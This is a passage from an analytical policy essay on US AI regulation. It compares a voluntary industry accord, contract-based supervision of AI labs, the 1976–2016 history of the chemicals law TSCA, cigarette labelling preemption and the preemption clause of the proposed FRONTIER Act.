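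The companies will also meet to agree on standards and best practices.

On paper the accord goes further than SB 53 by including independent audits, which California dropped from its bill. But Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or set a common testing method. The auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the auditors' findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it imposes no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A state might still try to use a company's public promise against it, as California is doing with OpenAI's earlier assurances.

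The signatories described the accord differently. Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", and said the same day that the United States should not "stifle" AI with restrictions. Amodei said that AI carries "very real risks" and that the way to address them was still under discussion, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step and wrote that it "should give people more confidence" in the technology. The text, which all seven signed, leaves room for legislation. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

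In the experiments, voluntary programs reassured people most, and weakened support for regulation most, when participation was full. Zuckerberg's post comes close to that condition by stressing that the leaders of "every major American lab" had signed. The accord's sentence saying that laws might come later does little to counter this effect, because it does not warn readers that voluntary controls may fail. Participants in the nudge experiments supported the tax again when they learned, at the moment of decision, that the nudge would achieve little. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) recommends presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal. The accord does this only faintly, and Trump's praise for self-policing undermines it.

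The accord could displace a binding federal rule, however, only if such a rule had some chance of passing. Trump already opposed restrictions, so the accord probably did little to reduce that chance in the near term. It could do more damage in state legislatures, or in a later Congress, if companies cite it as proof that the industry is already handling audits. It did not stop California, where in November the governor's panel recommended mandatory testing and the Attorney General sued OpenAI. But those steps followed serious incidents, and an autumn without such incidents would have been a better test of whether the accord reassures anyone.

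### Supervision by contract

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), published the month after the accord, proposes a small start and tries to keep it from being mistaken for the solution. It asks AI companies to begin by publishing who can stop a training run or a release, how long each new system took to build, and how long an independent team took to check it. Each company would also state in advance which checks it must finish before the next step. A company could do all this alone, without slowing down or revealing what its models can do.

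The next stage is a contract that places a supervisor inside each company. The supervisor could halt training above a set amount of computing, the release of models above a set capability level, or the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. Companies would fund supervision through a common pool, so that no company directly pays its own inspectors. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive. An auditor under the White House accord can tell the board that a control has failed, but the accord gives it no power to stop the model's release.

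Rosenbacke and colleagues say plainly that their contract binds only those who sign it. A company that could lose years of work to a stop can withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country. They propose that the stops take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, so that the first to sign aren't the only ones held back. Lasting oversight will need a statute with licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions, and they write that the contract "is not a substitute". The contract is meant to build expertise and expectations while legislators write the law.

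They also expect the false sense of safety to appear, predicting that every company will express support, most will publish something fluent but impossible to check, and the market will conclude that somebody is handling the problem. Their remedy is to publish inadequate answers as non-answers, with the company's name attached. This is better than a general disclaimer because people learn that a particular measure is failing at about the time they might be relying on it. But the independent body that would judge the answers with authority doesn't exist yet, so for now the job falls to journalists, investors and rival companies.

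The proposal's case for starting small rests partly on history. Before the US had a central bank, New York's banks policed one another through their clearing house, which could inspect members and suspend or expel those that fell short. The banks had agreed to this among themselves, and legislation later took over the job. Rosenbacke and colleagues collect fifty older mechanisms of this kind, from referees to product recalls, and observe that almost every one began as a single rule. They describe the collection as illustrative, and it can't show how often small starts grow into established mechanisms, because they chose only mechanisms that had done so. Three of the four researchers also work on tools for the sort of decision review they recommend. A fair count would include weak rules that stayed weak for decades. One clear candidate is the US chemicals law of 1976, which Congress did not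 overhaul until 2016.

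## US chemicals law, 1976 to 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collect information about industrial chemicals and restrict those that pose an "unreasonable risk". Congress began debating it in 1971. According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, industry and environmental groups both opposed it, and the stalemate ended only when Congress was about to adjourn in an election year and agreed to several compromises. The law was much stronger on paper than an AI transparency law because it let EPA ban chemicals. Because EPA could hardly ever use that power, TSCA worked mainly as a notification law for most of its first forty years.

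### What the maker of a new chemical had to file

A company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The notice described the chemical, how the company would make and dispose of it, the expected volume and uses, and the likely exposure of people and the environment. The company also had to submit any test data it had and describe whatever else it could reasonably find out about harmful effects. If EPA did nothing within 90 days, production could begin.

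A company notifying EPA of a new chemical did not have to test it first. In *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, EPA estimated that only about 15% of these notices contained health or safety test data. Tests could take more than a year, and some cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Testing could also create a reporting duty, because a company that found evidence of a substantial risk had to report it immediately.

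EPA filled the gap with models that predict a chemical's toxicity from tests on molecules of similar structure. A 2001 study by PPG Industries found that the models predicted toxicity to rainbow trout very well but were wrong about algae in roughly a quarter of comparisons. EPA thought its models raised false alarms more often than they missed dangers, and it used them to excuse about 80% of notices from detailed review.

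The public could check very little of this. About 95% of notices contained information that the company claimed as confidential, which EPA could not share even with state regulators. EPA challenged about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of those. This suggests that companies faced little risk in claiming too much as confidential. It doesn't show that most claims were unjustified, because EPA challenged the ones it found most doubtful.

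By 2005 companies had submitted notices for about 32,000 new chemicals, and EPA's reviews had reduced the risks of more than 3,500 of them, about one in nine. Companies withdrew over 1,600 notices, sometimes because EPA was about to impose controls. EPA ordered workplace controls or testing for over 1,200 other chemicals, and for about 570 it required a fresh notice before any significant new use.

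### Chemicals already on the market

About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when EPA began its reviews in 1979. Their makers could keep selling them without filing a notice, and EPA essentially had to presume they were safe, according to McGuireWoods' *Congress Overhauls Chemical Safety Law* (2016).

To make a company test one of these chemicals, EPA first had to issue a rule. For that it had to show that existing data were inadequate, that testing was necessary, and either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that companies made a lot of it and exposure was substantial. EPA therefore needed a good deal of evidence about a chemical before it could require a company to produce more. Each rule took two to ten years. EPA tried to negotiate voluntary tests instead, but in 1984 a federal court ruled that it could not substitute these for rules when an official committee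 had designated a chemical for testing. EPA later switched to enforceable agreements, which covered about 60 chemicals.

Restricting a chemical was even harder. EPA had to show that the risk was unreasonable after considering the chemical's benefits, the available substitutes and the economic effects of a rule. It had to choose the "least burdensome" requirement that would protect people adequately. If another federal law could deal with the risk, EPA had to explain why using TSCA was in the public interest. It also needed "substantial evidence" for its conclusions, a stricter test than courts normally apply to federal rules.

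GAO's 2005 figures show how little EPA had managed:

| Chemicals | Number |
|---|---|
| On EPA's list of chemicals in commerce | About 82,000 |
| Already on the market in 1979 | About 62,000 |
| Covered by a rule requiring tests | 185 |
| Reviewed by EPA, out of the original 62,000 | About 2% |
| Existing chemicals or groups restricted | 5 |

Progress had been slow from the start. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) reported that EPA had complete test data for only six chemicals, and GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2013) counted only five restrictions. EPA achieved less with its general power than that count suggests, because Congress itself had ordered one of the restrictions, the ban on PCBs, in the 1976 act, and a court had struck down most of another, the ban on asbestos.

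### The asbestos rule

EPA began work on asbestos in 1979. An expert panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, and EPA concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products in three stages, ending in 1996. It expected the rule to save 202 lives, or 148 if lives saved later were given less weight, and to cost $450 million to $800 million.

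Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the rule. The Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) gives several reasons:

- EPA had compared a total ban with no further regulation under TSCA, without calculating what warning labels or stricter workplace controls would achieve. The court said that EPA should have begun with the least burdensome option and worked out the costs and benefits of each. EPA thought this pointless because no level of exposure was safe, but the court replied that Congress had not told it to reduce risk to zero.
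- Some of the bans were very expensive for what they achieved. Banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. Banning shingles would have saved a third of a life, at a rate of $72 million to $106 million per life.
- EPA had refused to assess the dangers of substitutes, some of which also caused cancer. It had not studied whether cars designed for asbestos brakes would crash more often with other brakes, although a study it had commissioned raised the possibility.
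- After the public hearings had closed, EPA added new exposure estimates that manufacturers had no chance to dispute. They supplied almost 80% of the expected benefit of banning gaskets.

The expensive bans were a small part of the rule. EPA's estimates for the whole rule average only about $2.2 million to $5.4 million per life saved, because brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the expected savings. The judges called EPA's work on these products impressive and were "tempted to uphold" that ban on the numbers alone. EPA might have done better with a narrower rule, a proper study of brake safety and no late estimates, so the defeat was partly EPA's fault rather than the statute's. Still, even EPA's strongest case failed after the agency had spent ten years on one of the best-studied carcinogens in the world.

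The court left EPA free to ban future uses of asbestos, as well as products that nobody was making when the rule came out. It sent the rest of the rule back for reconsideration, so EPA could have tried again with a fuller analysis. Instead, EPA never again tried to prohibit a chemical's use under the original act, which people came to regard as a "dead letter" (Rothschild, 2024).

### What moved Congress

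Congress knew about these problems long before it fixed them. In September 1994, GAO told it in the subtitle of *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) that legislative changes could make the act more effective. Congress took another 22 years to act, and the main change in that time was in the chemical industry's position.

State law was one reason a stronger federal law began to appeal to companies that sold nationally. Under the 1976 act, federal law generally displaced state restrictions only on chemicals that EPA had regulated, as the Congressional Research Service explains. EPA regulated so few that states were largely free to write their own rules. Washington and Maine passed laws on chemicals in children's products in 2008, and other states restricted individual chemicals. National companies had to follow all of these laws, and a stronger federal law could replace some of them.

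Foreign law pushed in the same direction. A 1999 Canadian act required the government to sort through existing chemicals and assess the most worrying ones. The European Union then adopted REACH, which requires companies to register and supply data on chemicals they make or import in quantities of a metric ton or more a year. American companies that exported to Europe would have to produce data there that TSCA didn't require at home. In 2005 industry representatives told GAO they would not object to giving EPA the same information, since the extra cost would be small.

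Walmart and Target also introduced policies on hazardous ingredients in 2013, so manufacturers could lose their biggest customers for a chemical even if it was legal everywhere. The effect of these policies is hard to separate from that of state law, but both gave manufacturers a reason to want federal safety findings that people would believe.

Most of the bargaining concerned how much state law Congress would displace. A 2013 bill by Senators Frank Lautenberg, a Democrat, and David Vitter, a Republican, would have displaced a great deal of state law. Lautenberg died soon afterwards, and Senator Tom Udall took over the negotiations. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, wrote in March 2015 that the revised bill displaced more state law than the 1976 act but much less than the 2013 bill (EDF 2015). Senator Barbara Boxer, who had written a rival version, eventually supported the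 final text as "better than current law" (Congressional Record). President Obama signed the Lautenberg Act on June 22, 2016.

### The 2016 bargain

| | 1976 act | 2016 act |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chemicals | EPA could review them, with no deadline | EPA must pick priorities, finish each evaluation within about three years and issue any rule within two more, with extensions; courts can enforce the deadlines |
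| Safety standard | EPA weighed risk against cost and had to choose the least burdensome remedy | EPA judges risk without regard to cost and must act if it is unreasonable; cost affects only the choice of remedy |
| Testing | EPA needed a rule based on findings about risk or exposure | EPA can order tests without first showing a risk |
| New chemicals | Production could begin after 90 days unless EPA acted | Production cannot begin until EPA has made a finding about risk; EPA must impose controls if the chemical may be dangerous or data are insufficient |

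Companies now also pay fees towards the cost of the reviews. The deadlines and the duty to restrict dangerous chemicals matter as much as the new powers, because under the old law EPA could avoid a difficult rule by not starting one. The law firm K&L Gates notes that the old law set no deadlines for assessing or restricting chemicals.

The change for new chemicals turned a notification system into a form of licensing, because a company can no longer go ahead if EPA doesn't respond. Whether Congress meant this to change EPA's practice is still disputed. Dimitrios Karakitsos, a lead Senate staffer on the 2016 negotiations, testified in January 2026 that Congress had meant to write into law how EPA already reviewed new chemicals.

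In return, states lost some of their freedom to regulate. Once EPA restricts a chemical, or finds that it poses no unreasonable risk, states generally can't restrict it for the uses and risks that EPA considered. They also usually can't adopt new restrictions on a high-priority chemical while EPA is evaluating it. But states kept the restrictions they had adopted before April 22, 2016, along with older laws such as California's Proposition 65, and they can still require companies to disclose information. Toxic-Free Future's *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* says that the act "unduly infringed" state authority, but that states can still take the lead on many chemicals, if not most. Industry had wanted a single set of federal rules but got them one chemical at a time, as EPA wrote them.

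### Results since 2016

In its first ten years, the new law led to restrictions on at least five chemicals, as many as the old law had in forty. They cover the solvents methylene chloride, perchloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride, the flame retardant decaBDE, and chrysotile asbestos. EPA's asbestos proposal covered the few remaining uses, such as diaphragms in chlorine plants and gaskets in chemical production. EDF (2022) supported the ban but wanted it to apply to both uses within 180 days, instead of EPA's proposed phase-in of more than two years.

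None of the five rules was secure in mid-2026, according to the National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). The Fifth Circuit was considering challenges to the asbestos and methylene chloride rules, and EPA was preparing to amend the rules on perchloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride. The Ninth Circuit had sent back the decaBDE rule because EPA lacked substantial evidence for leaving some kinds of exposure unregulated. The Fifth Circuit had applied the same standard of evidence in 1991, when it struck down EPA's first asbestos ban for going too far.

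EPA was also falling further behind its deadlines. A court had ordered it to finish ten risk evaluations by December 31, 2026, and it still had to propose rules for fourteen chemicals.

Reviews of new chemicals also slowed. At a House hearing in January 2026, a chemical company's regulatory director testified that EPA had received 593 notices in 2015 but 154 in 2025. The American Chemistry Council, an industry association, said that more than 80% of active reviews had passed the 90-day deadline and 60% had taken over a year. Tracey Woodruff, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, replied that EPA had approved the overwhelming majority of new chemicals since 2016 (Mondaq's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing On Legislation To Modernize TSCA*, 2026). Both sides can be right, because a review that nearly always ends in approval can still take so long that a company gives up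 or launches its product abroad.

It is less clear how much of the delay comes from the law itself. Richard Engler, speaking for an industry coalition at a Senate hearing in March, blamed vague wording that leads EPA to find that most new chemicals "may present" a risk. Michal Freedhoff, who ran the chemicals office under President Biden, pointed out that about a quarter of EPA's staff had left in the past year (National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation*, 2026). Under the 1976 act, an understaffed EPA let new chemicals through, but under the current licensing system, understaffing holds them up.

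Republicans in Congress proposed loosening the law in 2026. A House draft would have limited reviews of new chemicals to the uses the company named and allowed EPA to find a risk only if harm was "more likely than not". It would also have made controls on risky new chemicals optional (Bergeson & Campbell's *House Releases Discussion Draft Of Legislation To Modernize TSCA*, 2026). No Democrat fully supported the Senate's version, and in August more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law (SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026).

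In September Congress put off the amendments and extended EPA's power to charge fees only until December 11 (National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). Democrats then won both houses in the midterm elections (Aidala, *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, 2026), which probably makes substantial loosening less likely for now. The 2016 law has therefore been hard to reverse so far, but this could also be because many people still think it is needed.

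### Notification or the burden of proof?

For most of its history, TSCA looks like a substitute for a stronger law. For 25 years after the 1991 asbestos decision, EPA could barely restrict chemicals under TSCA, yet Congress left it in place. But we don't know what would have happened without it. Congress had been deadlocked for five years before 1976, so the alternative then may well have been no law at all. The case for substitution is stronger after 1991, when EPA's main power to restrict chemicals had visibly failed and politicians could still say that EPA regulated them. Even for that period, there is little direct evidence that the existing law, rather than ordinary industry opposition, delayed a better one.

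Notification probably wasn't the main problem. Companies had to file notices for new chemicals, and EPA, which could impose controls while data were missing, acted on about one in nine. For the 62,000 existing chemicals, EPA had to prove unreasonable risk and justify the remedy, and it restricted only five chemicals or groups. The comparison makes the notice system look somewhat more effective than it was, because new chemicals had no established producers or customers to defend them, and some companies withdrew their notices for commercial reasons. But a gap this large is hard to explain without the difference in the burden of proof.

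Europe offers some further support for this explanation. Companies there had to submit test data with their notices for new chemicals, and the EU adopted REACH about a decade before Congress overhauled TSCA. This evidence is only suggestive, because European politics differs in many other ways. The restrictions the US has adopted since 2016 also fit the explanation, although the deadlines and fees Congress added when it eased the burden of proof may also have contributed.

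The burden of proof also weakened TSCA as a stepping stone, because it kept EPA from learning much about the safety of chemicals. In 1998 EPA looked for six basic kinds of safety data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest quantities. It found all six for only 7% of them and none for 43%. Because so few companies had to run the tests, reports under the act provided little evidence for stronger rules. The act did give Congress a list of chemicals, an experienced agency and a text to amend, but most of the pressure for reform came from states and foreign governments.

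The frameworks published under SB 53 avoid some of this, but like the 1976 act, SB 53 doesn't require any particular test. The burden of proof will become an issue only if legislators give the state power to restrict models. If they then require an agency to prove that a model is dangerous before it can demand tests, the agency will have the same problem EPA had, needing evidence of danger to order the tests that would provide it. States could push Congress to fix that problem because EPA's inactivity had left them free to regulate chemicals themselves. A federal AI law that blocked state rules from the start would take that freedom away.

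## When a federal minimum blocks stronger state rules

A federal transparency law could prevent stronger rules even if everyone knew it was modest. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can pass a modest national rule and forbid states to add to it, which is called preemption. States then cannot require anything stronger until Congress acts again.

### Floors and ceilings

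Federal law can displace state law in several ways:

- Express preemption relies on a clause in the federal statute that names the kinds of state law it displaces.
- Conflict preemption needs no clause. A state law gives way if a company cannot obey both it and federal law, or if it obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.
- Field preemption needs no clause either. A court concludes that federal regulation of a subject, such as the safety of nuclear power plants, is so thorough that Congress left the states no room in it.

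A state rule does not conflict with federal law merely because it is stricter. If federal law gives developers 15 days to report an incident and a state gives them three, a developer that reports within three days obeys both. Without a preemption clause, the state rule would usually survive unless a court decided that Congress had chosen 15 days as a deliberate compromise.

A hypothetical clause in the Act might read, "No state may enforce an incident-reporting rule that is less strict than this Act." The three-day rule would then stand, and federal law would be a floor. If the clause said "different from" instead of "less strict than", the three-day rule would be void, and federal law would be a ceiling as well. Companies' federal duties would be the same under either wording, so anyone who read only the duties in the bill would miss the change.

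### The cigarette label

In 1964 the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then adopted a rule requiring cigarette packs and advertisements to warn that smoking could cause death from cancer. Before the rule took effect, Congress passed a 1965 labelling act that required a milder warning on packs, that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The act barred any requirement for other health statements on packs and, until July 1969, for warnings in advertisements.

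This is better evidence of substitution than the chemicals law, because we know the weak law replaced a stronger rule that the FTC had already adopted. The tobacco companies disputed the FTC's power to issue that rule and might have defeated it in court, but they no longer needed to once Congress passed the weak law.

As the 1969 expiry date approached, the FTC revived its plan for warnings in advertisements, the Federal Communications Commission proposed to ban cigarette commercials, and California's senate voted for an advertising ban. Congress responded with a second act, which strengthened the label and banned cigarette commercials on radio and television. The act also permanently barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of properly labelled cigarettes. The expiry date had forced Congress to return to the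 subject, which gave smokers tougher federal rules but left the states with less power than before.

In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court decided which claims this left open to injured smokers. Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. Her family's claims depended partly on whether a state "requirement" includes a duty that juries enforce by awarding damages. The Court held that the 1965 act did not block damages claims. The controlling opinion treated some of these claims as requirements under the broader 1969 wording, because the prospect of paying damages can govern a company's conduct much as a regulation does.

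The family could therefore no longer argue that Liggett's advertisements after 1969 should have carried more or clearer warnings, or that the advertisements had neutralized the warning label by making smoking look attractive. It could still argue that the company had broken an express promise, lied about important facts or conspired to hide them. Claims about poor testing and research also survived if they did not depend on advertising. The surviving claims generally require evidence of what a company promised or knew, which is harder to get than a copy of an advertisement. The family dropped the case later that year.

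When Congress has written no such clause, a case can go differently, as *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) did. Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug and it entered an artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug's label, but a Vermont jury found the warning inadequate. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict by six votes to three. Nothing in federal drug law expressly displaced her claim, and FDA rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen a warning without waiting for permission, so the company could have complied with both federal and state law. The Court gave no weight to the FDA's 2006 announcement that its labelling decisions preempted suits like this one.

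### Preemption with little in exchange

The first attempts to override state AI laws offered almost no federal safety rules in their place. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Butler's *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* (2025) reports that the provision would have taken federal funding from states that enforced AI regulations. Its supporters then tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

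Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the government considers "onerous". But as Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), pointed out, a president cannot repeal a state statute by order.

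In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). After *Wyeth*, courts are unlikely to accept that view merely because the FTC holds it.

Federal pressure may still weaken or stop state AI laws before any court rules. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law based on notices while lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were pending. The old law was already controversial, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, proposed a frontier transparency bill much like SB 53. It passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate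 after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", which the order could not do. Its legislative framework would have left states their general laws, child protection, zoning and rules for their own use of AI. The framework opposed a new federal rulemaking body for AI, as Lennett (2026) notes in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, so Congress would have displaced state rules without creating an agency to write new ones.

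### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered states and safety advocates more in return for preemption. Their discussion draft of June 4, 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, combined preemption with federal transparency duties and independent audits. They narrowed the preemption when they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July, and in November Trahan proposed narrowing it further.

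| | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trahan's November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules displaced | Those "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | New substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting | Rules in these areas that are less protective than the federal act |
| Stronger state rules in the same area | Displaced | Displaced | Kept |
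| End date for preemption | After three years | None | Full text not released |

Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) found no existing statute that used the June draft's wording. He expected courts to judge a state law by what it does in practice, whatever its drafters call it. The Supreme Court, for example, struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only federal law could regulate. By the same reasoning, the June draft could have blocked state child-safety rules for chatbots if companies could meet them only by changing how they train a model. Bullock considered the draft's federal provisions the best yet proposed, but thought the preemption made the whole bill harmful. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans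 and one independent had asked Congress in a letter to remove the preemption.

Section 9 of the July bill avoids most of that breadth. It preserves generally applicable laws, rules for those who use or deploy AI, and protections for minors. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the section as aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. But the full text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the same office, has several problems that the summary does not mention.

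The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations a state adopts after the federal act, which would spare SB 53, or any obligations beyond those in the act, which would not. The sponsors' summary supports the second reading, but a court might not adopt it.

Section 9 also protects more companies than the act regulates. The federal duties apply only to developers of models above the computing threshold that SB 53 also uses, while the bar on state rules covers anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. If a smaller model turned out to be dangerous, its developer would have no duties under the act, and no state could require the developer to report catastrophic risks. The act lets a federal official raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. Every increase would release more developers from federal duties without returning them to state control.

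The federal act would give large developers at least a year after enactment to publish a framework, but section 9 has no delayed start. During that time, California might be unable to enforce its own duty to publish one, even though the federal duty had not yet begun.

It is less clear whether section 9 would block direct safety standards. A state law that only forbade the release of unreasonably dangerous models, a ban SB 1047 would have imposed, might survive because it would require no disclosure, audit or incident report. But the state could not order the routine outside tests and reports that would show whether companies met the standard. Section 9 would very probably block the independent testing that California's panel recommended. It might not affect the proposed shutdown power, though companies could argue that other wording in the section implies that states may not regulate releases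 at all.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI would be fairly safe from federal preemption because it rests on general laws. A state that had lost the power to decide what a company must disclose could still punish the company for misleading the public, as with cigarettes.

Trahan's outline of November 19 would turn section 9 into a floor. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by December 1, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The July bill went to committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no later action. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so any version will have to be introduced in the next Congress. Democrats will then control both houses, but their 56 senators fall short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, and Trump can veto what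 they pass. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that neither Butler nor Fiefia, at a panel on December 1, expected a comprehensive AI law within a year.

### The case for a single national rule

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, told that panel that some state laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do it. He argued that small businesses find such conflicts hardest to manage and may withdraw from some states.

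This argument is good for online services in general but much weaker for frontier safety laws, whose transparency provisions Bullock describes as substantially identical in California, New York and Illinois. These laws' heaviest duties fall on a few very rich companies. The cost could become serious if twenty more states wrote incompatible audit rules, but that has not happened.

AI's interstate reach is a better reason for national rules. A developer usually trains a model once and releases it everywhere, so a strict law in one large state can determine what people in all the others get, even though they did not elect that state's legislators. An AI-assisted cyberattack or epidemic would also cross state borders. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

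The federal government also has more expertise. Illinois will require audits, but Bullock points out that its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Companies choose and pay their auditors, who may then compete for business by being lenient. The Commerce Department could write detailed audit rules and revoke the licenses of lenient auditors. Without a statute, the federal government improvises with existing powers. In June 2026 it used export controls to keep foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw public access.

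These arguments support a national minimum more clearly than a ban on stronger state rules. The case for a ban also depends on those additional rules doing harm. A state license that delayed a model across the country plausibly could, but it is hard to see how a shorter reporting deadline would, since a company could send everyone the same report on the earlier date.

### The $600 billion estimate

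In November 2025 Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the tech trade group CCIA, estimated that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion would come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate therefore depends on state laws slowing adoption, preemption speeding it up, faster adoption raising productivity, and the government taxing the gains. CCIA made its own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

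Federal taxes take roughly a sixth of national output, so $561 billion in revenue implies more than $3 trillion in extra output. The total saving would fall to about $320 billion if preemption had half the assumed effect on revenue, and to about $39 billion if it had none. The estimate covers only the federal budget, so it leaves out most of what people would lose if state laws had been preventing harm.

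We can learn little about section 9 from Wagener's estimate that broad preemption is worth $600 billion. Wagener published it eight months before the FRONTIER Act appeared, in an analysis that counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Section 9 is aimed at three statutes, which mainly govern the largest developers, and leaves states free to regulate how businesses use AI. Even if the estimate were right, the share that came from blocking stronger frontier safety laws could be close to zero.

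### What the states contribute

State laws have already served as experiments for Congress. According to Bullock, some of the June draft's transparency provisions copied SB 53 almost word for word. Illinois could next provide evidence on whether audits are useful when companies choose their own auditors. A federal ceiling would prevent states from trying a different arrangement, and any mistake in the federal audit rules would apply everywhere, with no other state rules to compare them to.

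States also give companies a reason to bargain. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, which Bullock describes as replacing state laws with essentially nothing. A year later he accepted mandatory audits to win a Democratic partner for preemption. Trahan attributes her change of position to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, so state laws were not the only influence. But the industry valued preemption because states had passed laws and looked likely to pass more. State restrictions had similarly helped persuade chemical companies to negotiate before 2016. If Congress grants permanent preemption in exchange for today's duties, it will have less to offer the industry when it wants stronger ones.

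An end date would preserve some of this pressure, as it did with cigarette advertising. Fiefia thinks even a three-year freeze is too long, calling it "a lifetime in AI". The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no end date. Bullock worried that the June draft might lock in an inadequate 2026 framework indefinitely, because Congress passes AI laws much less readily than the states do. That worry applies more strongly to section 9, within the three subjects it covers.

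### Deciding which law is more protective

A federal minimum solves this problem only if someone can tell which law is stricter. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act are already hard to rank. SB 53's $500 million threshold counts only the previous year's revenue, whereas the FRONTIER Act's corresponding tier requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years.

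A frontier model developer that earned $600 million last year but spent only $800 million on AI in three years would face the heavier duties of California's SB 53, but not those of the federal FRONTIER Act. A developer that earned $100 million and spent $1.5 billion on AI in three years would face only the federal act's heavier duties. SB 53 would protect the public better against the first company, and the FRONTIER Act against the second. The laws also define incidents differently. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control over a frontier model, whereas SB 53 counts one only if it causes death or injury.

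A court that compared the federal and state laws as wholes would have to weigh a broader definition of an incident against wider coverage of companies. Comparing them provision by provision is easier and more favorable to the states, because each stricter state duty could survive on its own. Trahan's outline includes a federal floor, but which comparison it would require will be unclear until she releases the full text.

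If a company sued to block a state law, judges would decide by default, and different courts could disagree for years. Congress could give the job to a federal agency instead, much as California needs a federal waiver for its own car emission standards. An agency would be quicker and more expert, but its decisions could change with the president, and the current administration has spent a year trying to get rid of state AI laws.

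Butler suggested at the December panel that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave direct disagreements between federal and state law to ordinary conflict preemption. This would avoid ranking whole statutes, and a state could still require incident reports within three days. Congress would need to say plainly that it intends only a minimum, or companies could argue that any stricter state rule upsets a balance Congress had struck.

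## How early rules build support and capacity for later ones

State AI laws have already affected bargaining in Congress by giving members a text to copy and companies a reason to negotiate. Political scientists call such effects policy feedback. A law changes people's interests, beliefs and abilities, and these shape the next law. Anyone who expects transparency laws to be stepping stones assumes that policy feedback will favor stronger rules when the evidence justifies them.

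### Small steps and their consequences

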